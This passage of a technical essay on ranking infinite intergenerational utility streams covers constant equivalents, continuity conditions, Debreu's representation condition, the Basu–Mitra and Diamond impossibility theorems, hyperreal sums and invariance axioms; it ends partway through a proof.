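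Only step 1 uses monotonicity. Without it, a stream may be worse than every available constant stream. Suppose a planner dislikes inequality between dates and values a stream at its discounted utility, with δ = 0.9, minus the gap between its highest and lowest entries. The stream c = (1, 0, 0, …) then has value 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, although it dominates the stream of zeros, which has value 0. If utility cannot fall below zero, B is empty and c has no constant equivalent. If utility can be negative, the constant equivalent of c is −0.9, lower than any of its entries.

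So monotonicity is a convenient way to place a stream between two constant streams, but any other assumption that does this would also work. *On the representation of preference orders on sequence spaces* (Banerjee, 2014) gives sufficient conditions for a representation without assuming that the order is monotone or continuous. The paper also discusses inequity aversion, which is a natural reason to give up monotonicity.

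### One constant equivalent or many

The proof allows a stream to have several constant equivalents. Suppose a planner ranks streams by their lowest entry but treats all streams whose lowest entry is at least 0.5 as equally good. The constant streams at 0.6 and 0.9 then tie, and any stream whose entries are all at least 0.5 has every level from 0.5 upwards as a constant equivalent.

Assigning each stream the lowest of its constant equivalents represents the order despite these ties. Two indifferent streams have the same set A, so they receive the same number. If x ≻ y, the constant stream assigned to x is strictly better than the one assigned to y, so by monotonicity its level is higher. However, the planner loses a clear interpretation of the number, since a value of 0.5 might describe a steady level of 0.5 or 0.9.

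Weak Pareto ensures that constant equivalents are unique, but so does the weaker condition that higher constant streams are strictly better than lower ones. Ranking streams by their lowest entry, without a ceiling, meets this condition and gives every stream exactly one constant equivalent, even though it violates weak Pareto.

Translation invariance is another way to obtain uniqueness. Under this condition, adding the same constant to every date of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged. Together with monotonicity and a single strict preference between constant streams, such as 1 ≻ 0, it makes every higher constant strictly better. If a steady 0.31 were no better than a steady 0.30, subtracting 0.30 from both would make a steady 0 at least as good as a steady 0.01. Repeatedly adding 0.01 to both sides would then make 0.01 at least as good as 0.02, and so on up to 1. By transitivity,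 0 would be at least as good as 1, which contradicts 1 ≻ 0. The same argument works for a difference of any size. If the steps pass 1 without landing on it, monotonicity makes the constant they reach at least as good as 1.

The planner who sees no improvement above 0.5 violates translation invariance. Constant streams at 0.6 and 0.9 tie, but subtracting 0.5 from both gives 0.1 and 0.4, and the planner prefers the second.

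Dong-Xuan and Bich use these assumptions, along with a form of continuity and a preference for smoothing utility over time. They cite a 2004 proof by Alain Chateauneuf and Yann Rébillé that the resulting orders are those with a unique constant equivalent of a particular shape. A unique constant equivalent exists even without the preference for smoothing, which affects only its shape.

### How much continuity is necessary

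For monotone weak orders that rank higher constants strictly above lower ones, scalar continuity is necessary as well as sufficient for every stream to have a constant equivalent. If x has the constant equivalent I(x), then A contains exactly the levels from I(x) upwards and B those from I(x) downwards. Both sets include I(x), so both are closed. For these orders, assuming directly that every stream has a constant equivalent, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do, is therefore equivalent to assuming scalar continuity.

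The decision theorists Veronika Köbberling and Peter Wakker, whom Ghosh and colleagues quote, give some reason to prefer the direct version. They argue that the main empirical meaning of continuity lies in the solutions it guarantees exist, and that it is more natural to state this explicitly. We can ask a planner which steady level would be exactly as good as a given stream, but we cannot observe whether a set of levels is closed, because that depends on infinitely many comparisons.

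Many authors assume stronger forms of continuity. Mixture continuity concerns weighted averages λx + (1 − λ)y of two streams. For any third stream z, the weights λ at which the average is at least as good as z must form a closed set, and likewise for those at which it is at most as good. Every constant level between two others is a weighted average of them, so mixture continuity implies scalar continuity. (Uyanik and Khan use "scalar continuity" more broadly, as a name for a family of conditions that includes mixture continuity.)

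Sup-norm continuity requires that if streams x¹, x², x³, … approach x in the sup norm and each is at least as good as z, then x is also at least as good as z. The same must hold when "at least as good as" is replaced by "at most as good as". A small change in the weight λ moves a weighted average of two bounded streams only a small distance in the sup norm, so sup-norm continuity implies mixture continuity.

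For monotone orders the converse also holds. Suppose there are streams arbitrarily close to x that are at least as good as z. Any stream within ε of x is no higher at any date than x + ε, the stream that adds ε to x at every date. By monotonicity, x + ε is therefore at least as good as z for every positive ε. Since x + ε is an average of x and x + 1 with weight ε on x + 1, mixture continuity implies that the ranking still holds as ε goes to zero, so x is at least as good as z. The argument for "at most as good" is the same with x − ε.

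Scalar continuity is weaker than either. Suppose a planner values a stream at its lowest entry if any entry falls below a decent minimum of 0.5, and at its highest entry otherwise. This rule is monotone and gives each constant stream its own level, so every stream has a constant equivalent. But raising the first entry of (0.49, 1, 1, …) to 0.5 raises the stream's value from 0.49 to 1, so mixture continuity fails.

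Translation invariance rules out such a jump. If x is equivalent to a constant stream of I(x), then x + ε is equivalent to a constant stream of I(x) + ε, so raising every entry by ε raises the constant equivalent by ε. The three forms of continuity then coincide, so the mixture continuity that Dong-Xuan and Bich assume is no stronger than scalar continuity.

A much stronger condition is continuity under date-by-date convergence. Ghosh and colleagues test it on the rule that ranks streams by their lowest entry. The streams (2, 0, 0, …), (2, 2, 0, …), (2, 2, 2, 0, …) and so on converge at each date to the constant stream of 2s. Each has a lowest entry of 0, but the limit's lowest entry is 2, so the rule fails date-by-date continuity. Every stream in the sequence is at sup-norm distance 2 from the limit, so sup-norm continuity does not apply to this sequence.

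The table compares three rules, for streams whose entries all lie within common limits.

| Rule | Scalar continuity | Mixture and sup-norm continuity | Date-by-date continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest entry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lowest entry, then highest once all reach 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

With finitely many dates and monotone preferences, most of these differences disappear. Ghosh and colleagues prove that mixture continuity, Wold's condition and full continuity are equivalent away from the boundary of the set of bundles if, whenever one alternative is better than another, a third ranks strictly between them. With infinitely many dates, mixture continuity is still equivalent to the version of Wold's condition that uses only straight lines, but neither implies date-by-date continuity. A planner can thus have a constant equivalent for every stream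 without treating changes in the remote future as negligible.

### What remains without continuity

A planner can have an ethical reason to violate scalar continuity. Suppose there are two dates, with utility levels between 0 and 1, and the planner adds the two levels, plus a bonus of 1 if the level at date 0 is at least 0.5, where the present generation escapes poverty. Then (0.4, 0.8) has value 1.2 and (0.5, 0.2) has value 1.7. Constant pairs have values below 1 if their level is below 0.5 and values of at least 2 otherwise, so neither (0.4, 0.8) nor (0.5, 0.2) has a constant equivalent.

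For both of these pairs, A contains all levels from 0.5 upwards and B contains all levels below 0.5. Together the two sets cover the interval, but they share no level because B does not include its limit, 0.5. Pairs without a constant equivalent occupy a quarter of the area of the square of all possible pairs. Some infinite streams also lack a constant equivalent if the planner adds such a bonus to discounted utility.

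Yet the sum with its bonus still represents the planner's preferences. The level 0.5 also gives some information about the two pairs, since both are better than every steady level below it and worse than every steady level above it.

This part of the diagonal method works for every monotone weak order. By monotonicity and transitivity, if a level belongs to A, so do all higher levels, and if a level belongs to B, so do all lower ones. If higher constants are strictly better, A and B share at most one level. Since they also cover the interval, the infimum of A (its greatest lower bound) equals the supremum of B (its least upper bound). This number is the cut level of x, written c(x). Steady levels above it are strictly better than x, and steady levels below it are strictly worse. The steady level c(x) may be better than x, worse than x, or equally good, and it is a constant equivalent only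 if it is equally good.

Cut levels give a weak representation, which means that

if x ≽ y, then c(x) ≥ c(y).

To see why, suppose c(y) were higher than c(x). A constant stream at a level between them would be worse than y and better than x, so y would be strictly better than x. The converse can fail, since the pairs (0.4, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2) both have cut level 0.5 although the second is strictly better. If some constant streams tie, the infimum of A and the supremum of B may differ, but each still gives a weak representation.

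A planner can often turn this into a full representation by opening up the scale wherever streams with the same cut level are not all indifferent. Suppose this happens only at countably many levels θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, …, and that for each of them a function vₙ with values between 0 and 1 represents the order among the streams with cut level θₙ. Insert an extra stretch of length 2⁻ⁿ into the scale at θₙ, and use vₙ to arrange those streams along it. The value of a stream is then

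W(x) = c(x) + (the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k with θₖ < c(x)) + 2⁻ⁿvₙ(x),

where the last term appears only if c(x) = θₙ. A stream with a higher cut level gets a higher value, because it lies beyond every stretch inserted at a lower level. Streams with the same cut level are in the right order because vₙ puts them there. The inserted stretches have a total length of at most 1, so W stays finite. In the example with the bonus, the only level that needs an extra stretch is 0.5.

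Mitra and Ozbek found in 2013 that a ranking can have a representation W even if scalar continuity fails to a limited extent. But W(x) is then no longer a constant utility level exactly as good as x, and relabelling the scale can't make it one if x has no such level.

### Debreu's condition

An older condition applies to any weak order, whether or not constant equivalents exist. The order has a representation exactly when there is a countable set of streams z₁, z₂, z₃, … such that whenever x ≻ y, some z in the set satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. Such a set is called order-dense. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, describes this result as well known and traces the modern proof to a theorem of Georg Cantor about ordered sets.

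The proof of sufficiency is short. A stream's score is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ for every zₙ it ties with and twice 2⁻ⁿ for every zₙ it is strictly better than. Indifferent streams have equal scores. If x ≻ y, then every zₙ adds at least as much to x's score as to y's, and the zₙ that lies weakly between them adds strictly more to x's. If that zₙ ties with y, it adds 2⁻ⁿ to y's score and twice that to x's. If it is better than y, it adds nothing to y's score and at least 2⁻ⁿ to x's. The score therefore represents the order.

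Wold's method is a special case in which the countable set comes from the diagonal. If every stream has a constant equivalent and x ≻ y, some rational number lies between I(y) and I(x), and the constant stream at that level ranks strictly between x and y. The constant streams at rational levels are countable, so they satisfy Debreu's condition.

Constant equivalents also avoid a continuity problem. A score like the one above may jump even where the preferences do not, because its values can have gaps between them. Debreu removed such gaps with a lemma that he stated in 1954 but, as Uyanik and Khan note, fully proved only in 1964. The values of the constant equivalent have no gaps, because a constant stream at any level θ has the value θ.

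The diagonal is useful for infinite streams because sup-norm continuity alone does not guarantee a representation. In *Existence, continuity and utility representation of strictly monotonic preferences*, Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2009) recall a 1995 result that every non-separable metric space has a continuous weak order without a representation. A space is non-separable if no countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Bounded streams form such a space under the sup norm, since there are uncountably many streams of zeros and ones and any two of them are a distance of 1 apart. Monotonicity excludes the orders without a representation because, together with continuity, it makes every stream equivalent to a constant stream on the diagonal, and the diagonal has a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to all its points.

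### Lexicographic preferences

Debreu's example of an order without a representation is the lexicographic order, which ranks streams by their first entry and uses the second only to break ties, the third only if the first two tie, and so on. Two dates are enough to show the problem. A steady 0.5 is worse than (0.5, 0.8) because it is equal at date 0 and lower at date 1. Any higher steady level is better than (0.5, 0.8) because it is higher at date 0. So A contains every level above 0.5 but not 0.5 itself. Only constant pairs have constant equivalents.

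No other numerical scale works either. Suppose W represented the order on pairs with entries between 0 and 1. For each level θ, the pair (θ, 1) is strictly better than (θ, 0), so their values under W bound an interval of positive length. A higher θ gives an interval further up the scale, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels θ and only countably many rationals. In terms of cut levels, the scale would have to include an extra stretch of positive length at every θ, and a finite scale cannot hold uncountably many of these.

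Whenever the order ranks one pair strictly above another, a third pair lies strictly between them. Ghosh and colleagues also call this property order density, but it is much weaker than Debreu's condition, because no countable set can supply all the pairs in between.

The lexicographic order also satisfies translation invariance, since adding the same constant to every entry does not change where two streams first differ or which is higher there. It satisfies strong Pareto too, so invariance cannot replace continuity. Adding some symmetry between dates need not help. Mitra and Ozbek (2014) show in *On Representation and Weighted Utilitarian Representation of Preference Orders* that an order on finite streams can satisfy strong Pareto, an invariance axiom and a minimal form of symmetry and still have no representation. With infinitely many dates, full finite anonymity and strong Pareto together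 leave many streams without constant equivalents.

The same argument about intervals shows why it matters that streams have countably many dates. Suppose instead that time runs continuously from 0 to 1. For each moment t, one path has utility 1 before t and 0 from t onwards, and a second path differs only in having utility 1 at t itself. Strong Pareto makes the second strictly better. The resulting intervals again do not overlap, and there are uncountably many of them, one for each moment. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro conclude that no weak order on such paths satisfies strong Pareto and has a representation. If every path had a unique constant equivalent, those equivalents would be a representation, so some paths must lack one. With countably many dates, ranking streams by a weighted sum of utilities avoids this problem if the weights are positive and have a finite sum, as discount weights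 do. In continuous time, the argument also fails if paths that differ only at a single moment count as the same path, as they usually do when economists integrate utility over time.

### A representation without ties

An order can have a representation and still give constant equivalents only to constant streams. Suppose again that there are two dates, with levels from 0 up to but not including 1, each written as a decimal that does not end in endless nines. The order ranks streams by the number formed by taking digits from the two levels in turn, so (0.58, 0.21) becomes 0.5281 and (0.21, 0.58) becomes 0.2518.

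Ranking pairs by this number gives an order with an explicit representation. It satisfies strong Pareto because, if one pair dominates another, the dominating pair has the higher digit where their combined numbers first differ. But different pairs have different numbers, so no two tie, and a non-constant pair has no constant equivalent.

The cut level of (0.58, 0.21) is 0.5, because a steady 0.5 becomes 0.55, which is higher than the pair's 0.5281, while every steady level below 0.5 becomes a number below 0.45. In general, non-constant pairs have cut levels with finitely many decimals, such as 0.5 or 0.37, so there are only countably many of these levels. This is why the order can have a representation although almost every pair lacks a constant equivalent.

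The construction extends to infinite streams by taking the first digit of date 0, then the second digit of date 0 and the first of date 1, then the third, second and first digits of dates 0, 1 and 2, and so on. A planner could recover every entry of the stream from the resulting number. But the number is not a level of well-being, since a steady 0.5281 would be strictly better than (0.58, 0.21), the two-date stream it encodes.

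## Why equal treatment and strong Pareto leave many streams without a constant equivalent

Suppose a planner accepts strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and ranks streams by one of the weak orders that Svensson proved to exist. Strong Pareto implies monotonicity, so scalar continuity would be enough to give every stream a constant equivalent. But no order that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity also satisfies scalar continuity, because no real-valued function can represent such an order.

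### The theorem of Basu and Mitra

In *Aggregating infinite utility streams with intergenerational equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function on streams satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The proof needs only streams of zeros and ones.

1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1, one for each date, for instance as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, and so on.
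2. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let L(p) be the stream with a one at every date whose rational is below p and a zero at every other date. Let H(p) be the same stream with its first zero changed to a one. By strong Pareto, H(p) ≻ L(p).
3. Take a real number q above p. Infinitely many rationals lie between p and q, so L(q) has all the ones of L(p) and infinitely many more, while H(p) has only one more. If L(q) also has a one at that date, L(q) dominates H(p). If not, move the extra one in H(p) to a date where L(q) has a one and L(p) has a zero. By finite anonymity the rearranged stream is as good as H(p), and L(q) dominates it. Either way, L(q) ≻ H(p).
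4. Suppose W is a real-valued function with both properties. The values W(L(p)) and W(H(p)) bound an interval of positive length, and by step 3 the interval for a higher q lies entirely above it. As with the lexicographic order, each of uncountably many intervals would need a rational number of its own, and there are too few rationals.

The table shows the first seven dates for p = 0.3 and q = 0.45.

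| Date | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| L(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neither H(0.3) nor L(0.45) dominates the other, because H(0.3) is higher at date 0 and lower at date 1. If we swap those two entries of H(0.3), L(0.45) is at least as high as the resulting stream at every date and higher at date 6.

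Discounted utility avoids the contradiction at step 3. If q is only slightly above p, the rationals between them appear late in the list, so the extra 1s in L(q) have little weight. The single extra 1 in H(0.3) comes at date 0 and has weight 0.1 at δ = 0.9. So H(0.3) can have the higher value, and the intervals overlap. Under finite anonymity, an early 1 counts for no more than a late 1, and the infinitely many extra 1s in L(q) always outweigh the single extra 1 in H(0.3).

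If every stream had a constant equivalent, the function *I* would represent the order and so satisfy both axioms. Therefore, under every Paretian, anonymous weak order on streams with levels in an interval, some streams have no constant equivalent.

### Diamond's theorem

Diamond (1965) had proved much earlier, in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, that no weak order satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity. This result follows from Basu and Mitra's theorem, since sup-norm continuity and monotonicity would give every stream a constant equivalent. By the same reasoning, even scalar continuity, the weakest form of continuity in the previous section, is incompatible with strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

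Diamond studied how much impatience various sets of axioms imply and when a continuous utility function exists, using both date-by-date convergence and the sup norm. With date-by-date convergence, continuity conflicts with finite anonymity and strong Pareto. By finite anonymity, c = (1, 0, 0, …) is as good as (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 0, …) and so on. These streams converge to zero at each date, so continuity makes the stream of zeros at least as good as c, but strong Pareto requires c to be strictly better.

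That sequence does not converge in the sup norm, because every stream in it is at distance 1 from the stream of zeros. A different example shows the conflict without a utility function. Let x be a stream whose entries run through all the rationals in [0, 1), and let z be the same stream with the entry 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, z ≻ x.

Adding 0.25 to every entry of x raises the dates that had 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Rearranging these four levels puts the 1 where x had 0 and returns the other three dates to their old levels. The result matches z at these dates and is higher everywhere else, so x + 0.25 is better than z. By the same argument with 1,000 evenly spaced levels instead of four, x + 0.001 is better than z. However small the gain, giving it to every date is better than raising one date from 0 to 1. As the gain ε shrinks, x + ε approaches x in the sup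 norm, so if the ranking were continuous, x would be at least as good as z.

In this example, a monotone, anonymous order that is continuous in the sup norm also violates strong Pareto. It must rank x and z as equally good, although one generation has utility 1 in z instead of 0 in x and no other generation is worse off.

### Which streams miss the diagonal

Mitra and Ozbek show as a corollary that a Paretian, anonymous weak order has uncountably many indifference classes that contain no constant stream. The streams in these classes therefore have no constant equivalent.

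To see why, suppose only countably many indifference classes contain no constant stream. Choose one stream from each of these classes and add all constant streams at rational levels. The resulting set is countable. Let x ≻ y. If x or y belongs to one of these classes, the stream chosen from that class lies weakly between them. Otherwise both have constant equivalents, and a constant stream at a rational level lies between them. The set thus meets Debreu's condition, so the order has a representation, which contradicts Basu and Mitra's theorem.

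The stream (0, 1, 1, …) is a simple example if the order agrees with the overtaking criterion wherever that criterion ranks two streams. Under strong Pareto, it is worse than a steady 1. But it is better than a steady 0.999, whose running total starts 0.999 ahead, loses 0.001 of that lead at each later date, and falls behind at date 1,000. The running total of any other steady level below 1 also falls behind eventually. The cut level of (0, 1, 1, …) is therefore 1, and since the stream is worse than a steady 1, it has no constant equivalent.

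Gorno and Monteiro (2026) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that, with a finite horizon of T dates, the sum of utilities satisfies both axioms. The constant equivalent is then the average, which for a zero followed by ones is 1 − 1/T and approaches 1 as T grows. With infinitely many dates, the stream still has a loss at date 0, but any reduction in the constant level, however small, is too large to match it.

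For every θ between 0 and 1, lowering the first entry of a steady θ to 0 likewise gives a stream that is worse than the steady θ but better than every lower steady level. A numerical scale would need a separate interval for each θ, and, as with the lexicographic order, the real line cannot hold that many. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove in general that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion. Basu and Mitra needed a more elaborate argument because strong Pareto and finite anonymity alone do not imply that (0, 1, 1, …) is better than a steady 0.999.

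Some orders put (0, 1, 1, …) far below a steady 1. Suppose a planner ranks streams by their greatest lower bound and breaks ties with one of Svensson's orders. The combined order satisfies both axioms, but it ranks (0, 1, 1, …) below every positive steady level and above a steady 0, so the stream's cut level is 0. Another order could tie the stream with a steady 0.6, since the grading principle does not rank that pair. The axioms therefore imply that some streams have no constant equivalent, but they don't always determine which ones.

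Greinecker and Nielsen constructed an extreme case, an order in which two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. A constant stream therefore ties only with itself, so no non-constant stream has a constant equivalent.

### Weakening Pareto or restricting the domain

Weakening strong Pareto does not always make a real-valued representation possible. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, replace it with a condition under which, roughly, a function need not increase when utility rises at only finitely many dates. No real-valued function satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity.

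An anonymous function can respond to a gain at a single date if it does not have to respect dominance at infinitely many dates. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, report that Alcantud in 2010 and Sakamoto in 2012 found anonymous functions that satisfy weak dominance, which requires that a gain at one date, with all others unchanged, be an improvement. These functions also favour transfers from better-off to worse-off dates.

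A simple version without the preference for transfers shows the drawback. It groups together streams that differ at only finitely many dates, chooses a reference stream in each group, and values a stream at the sum of its differences from its reference. The sum is finite, rises with every entry, and doesn't change under finite rearrangements. But the values are not useful for comparing streams in different groups. If every constant stream is the reference for its own group, all constant streams have value 0 and c = (1, 0, 0, …) has value 1, so c ranks above (1, 1, 1, …) even though c is 0 at every date after the first.

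Keeping monotonicity and dropping strictness is a more useful way to get constant equivalents. Long-run averages do this, but they make (0, 1, 1, …) exactly as good as a steady 1. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 upwards, ranking streams by their lowest entry satisfies both weak Pareto and finite anonymity. Every such stream has a lowest entry, which is its constant equivalent. But (0, 1, 1, …) then ties with a steady 0, so raising every generation except the first from 0 to 1 does not count as an improvement.

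Limiting the number of utility levels does not help with strong Pareto, because Basu and Mitra's proof uses only 0 and 1. Replacing Pareto with a condition on redistribution helps little. Dubey and Laguzzi study one such condition, infinite equity, which pairs infinitely many worse-off dates with better-off ones. It requires strict improvement when, in each pair, the worse-off date gains and the better-off date loses but stays better off. This can happen only if there are at least four utility levels, and with four, no anonymous real-valued function satisfies the condition. Without anonymity, such functions exist for up to seven levels, or up to five if they must also be monotone.

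Restricting the streams themselves is more promising. Suppose every stream consists of a finite list of rational levels followed by a cycle that repeats for ever, as the test streams a, b and c do. We can then rank two streams by their long-run averages and, if these are equal, by the long-run average of one stream's running lead over the other. This ranking is explicit, complete and transitive, and it satisfies both axioms. For instance, the lead of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) over a′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, …) runs 1, 0, 1, 0, …, with average 1/2, so a is better.

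There are only countably many such streams, so the ranking also has a real-valued representation. But (0, 1, 1, …) has no constant equivalent, since it ranks below a steady 1 and above every lower steady level. On this domain, a planner can therefore assign each stream a number that reflects its rank, but that number cannot always be an equally good steady level. The domain also excludes any policy whose effects never settle into a cycle.

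### One-way representations

A planner willing to leave some streams unranked might accept a weaker numerical representation. A Richter–Peleg representation gives equal values to streams that tie and a higher value to the better of two ranked streams. It can give unranked streams any values, so no one can recover the ranking from the numbers. But it still helps with decisions, because no available stream is strictly better than one with the highest value among them.

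Equal treatment rules out even a Richter–Peleg representation. According to Gorno and Monteiro, a function satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity exactly when it is a Richter–Peleg representation of the grading principle. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore implies that the grading principle has no such representation. The same is true of any ranking that keeps the grading principle's ties and strict preferences and adds others, because a function that represented the larger ranking would also represent the smaller one.

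Gorno and Monteiro trace the failure to a generalised form of Debreu's condition. No countable set of streams contains an intermediate stream for every strict comparison under the grading principle. For the streams in Basu and Mitra's proof, the principle ranks H(p) above L(p) for every p. It also ranks L(q) above H(p) whenever q is higher than p, so no stream can lie between L(p) and H(p) for two different values of p. Each p therefore needs its own intermediate stream.

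Using several functions at once does not help if there are only countably many. Banerjee and Dubey (2009), in *On multi-utility representation of equitable intergenerational preferences*, show that the impossibility persists under reasonable limits on the number of functions. For a countable list W₁, W₂, W₃, …, we can rescale each function to take values between 0 and 1 and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If x ≻ y by unanimity, every function gives x at least as high a value as y and some function gives it a higher one, so x has the higher sum. The sum would then be a Richter–Peleg representation.

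With uncountably many functions, a representation by unanimity is easy to construct. Each stream w defines a function that equals 1 for every stream at least as good as w and 0 for all others. Together these functions reproduce the grading principle, since x is at least as good as y exactly when no function gives y the higher value. The representation is uninformative, though, because each function only divides the streams into two classes.

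### Values beyond the real numbers

The missing value for (0, 1, 1, …) would have to be below 1 but above every real number less than 1. The hyperreal numbers include such values. They extend the real numbers with infinite numbers and with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions* (Pivato, 2008) defines a hyperreal-valued function on streams that gives a complete, Paretian ranking with equal treatment of generations.

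In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) values a stream by the hyperreal number that its sequence of running totals represents. Every hyperreal number is represented by a sequence of real numbers, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a set of positions that counts as large under a chosen free ultrafilter. A steady 1 has totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the corresponding number ω. The stream (0, 1, 1, …) has totals 0, 1, 2, …, so its value is ω − 1. Dividing a stream's value by ω gives its hyperreal average.

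| Stream | Hyperreal sum | Hyperreal average | Cut level | Real constant equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, …) | ω | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, …) | ω − 1 | 1 − 1/ω | 1 | none |
| b | ω − 10 | 1 − 10/ω | 1 | none |
| a | ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2 | 1/2 or 1/2 + 1/(2ω) | 1/2 | 1/2 or none |
| c | 1 | 1/ω | 0 | none |

The sums keep the order b ≻ a ≻ c and show by how much the streams differ. The two entries for a come from its running totals, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …. If the ultrafilter counts the even positions as large, a has the same sum as a steady 1/2, so it has a constant equivalent. If it counts the odd positions as large, a is slightly better than a steady 1/2 and has no constant equivalent. No one can write down a free ultrafilter, so neither answer is better justified than the other.

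Ord prefers to accept only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. These are exactly the comparisons made by the version of the overtaking criterion that requires only that one stream's running total stay ahead of the other's from some date on. The resulting order is explicit but incomplete. Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, though no one has yet defined a suitable average. If the two possible sums of a were weighted equally, the average would be ω/2 + 1/4.

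Hyperreal sums have an axiomatic basis. Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, considers rankings that are unaffected by finite rearrangements and are separable, meaning that dates at which two streams agree do not affect how they compare. Every such ranking that also satisfies a weak continuity condition compares streams by hyperreal sums. The utilities being added need not be real numbers. They can be real only if the ranking is Archimedean, which requires that enough repetitions of any gain, however small, outweigh any other gain at finitely many dates. A ranking that gives strict priority to the worst-off date violates this condition but can still be represented by sums.

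If utilities are real numbers, 1 − 1/ω cannot be the constant equivalent of (0, 1, 1, …), because no constant stream can give every generation that utility. Allowing hyperreal utilities would add the missing constant streams, but it would also add many other streams that need values of their own. Ord lists this as a limitation, because the method does not directly add up sequences of hyperreal numbers.

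Infinite values also change decisions under uncertainty. In Ord's theory, any positive real chance of a value of ω is worth more than any finite value. A one-in-a-million chance of a steady 1, with a steady 0 otherwise, is therefore better than a guarantee of a billion good generations followed by nothing. Ord considers it reasonable to give up the continuity axiom for gambles, or to allow infinitesimal probabilities, because some alternatives seem worth infinitely more than others.

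### The case for equal treatment and the case for a number

Frank Ramsey, who also proved the colouring theorem, wrote in 1928 that discounting one generation's utility relative to another's is "ethically indefensible". Stern (2018), in a paper with Hammond, sides with Ramsey and Suppes against Arrow, who accepted, perhaps reluctantly, Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory order on a wide enough set of streams treats everyone equally. The paper derives a utilitarian objective from an original position, in which people choose without knowing whose life they will have. Since they don't know their date of birth, they have no reason to favour early dates.

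The best reply to Arrow is that his argument depends on what "satisfactory" means. Svensson's orders satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto. They are not continuous and cannot be represented by real numbers, but the second limitation would be an odd reason to give later people less weight.

The best case for a number starts with its usefulness to a planner. No one can write down a complete order that satisfies both axioms, and the parts that can be written down do not determine which steady level a policy is worth. With a number in units of well-being, people can compare policies that were never on the same list, and they can challenge the number by asking whether the steady level is as good as the policy. The one-period loss that a real-valued average overlooks in (0, 1, 1, …) is also smaller than any permanent change in utility.

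That last point is less reassuring for the generation at date 0. Suppose one stream gives every generation 1, while another gives the first million generations 0 and every later generation 1.000001. Overtaking ranks the second stream higher because its total moves ahead after about a trillion dates, and the long-run average also ranks it higher. Having a number is therefore not enough to protect the first million generations. A weighted average can protect them only if individual dates have positive weight, and the weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights have an infinite sum.

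## How invariance axioms shape the constant equivalent

A planner who gives up finite anonymity or strong Pareto can have a constant equivalent for every stream, but monotonicity only places it between the stream's lowest and highest levels. The constant equivalent of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), for example, could be any number from 0 to 1. Invariance axioms narrow the range. Each requires the ranking of two streams to stay the same when both are changed in a particular way, and each corresponds to a property of the function I that assigns streams their constant equivalents. This section assumes that the ranking is a monotone weak order with scalar continuity that puts higher constant streams strictly above lower ones, so every stream has exactly one constant equivalent.

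### Adding a constant to every date

Under translation invariance, adding a constant k to every date of a stream raises its constant equivalent by k:

I(x + k) = I(x) + k.

Conversely, if the formula holds for every stream, adding k to two streams raises both constant equivalents by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

The formula and monotonicity together limit how fast I can change. Suppose x and y differ by at most d at every date. Then x never exceeds y + d, so I(x) ≤ I(y) + d, and the same argument with x and y exchanged gives I(y) ≤ I(x) + d. The constant equivalent therefore changes by at most the largest change at any date. If a planner's estimates of utility are off by up to 0.05 at every date, the constant equivalent is off by at most 0.05, however many of the estimates are wrong.

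The same two properties, with the sign reversed, define a risk measure in finance. Adding s in cash to a position lowers its risk by s, and the risk of a position is the least amount of cash that makes it acceptable (Hamel 2018, *Monetary Measures of Risk*). For streams, I(x) is the largest constant that one can subtract from every date of x and still have a stream at least as good as the zero stream. A planner who accepts translation invariance can therefore describe the whole ranking by a single set, the streams at least as good as the zero stream.

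### Scaling and mixing

Scale invariance is the condition that x ≽ y implies kx ≽ ky for every positive k. If we multiply both x and a steady I(x) by k, the tie between them survives, so

I(kx) = kI(x).

Scale invariance does not imply that multiplying a stream by a negative number multiplies its constant equivalent by the same number, because negative factors turn good dates into bad ones. For example, ranking streams by their lowest entry satisfies scale invariance, but it gives a the value 0 and −a the value −1.

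Convexity requires that if x and y are both at least as good as a steady θ, then so is the mixture λx + (1 − λ)y for every λ between 0 and 1. The mixture tends to be smoother than either stream. For example, the equal mixture of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and a′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is a steady 1/2.

Alone, convexity implies only that a mixture is worth at least as much as the less valuable of the two streams. With translation invariance it implies that I is concave:

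I(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λI(x) + (1 − λ)I(y).

1. Subtract I(x) from every date of x and I(y) from every date of y. Both new streams have constant equivalent zero.
2. By convexity, the mixture of the new streams is at least as good as zero.
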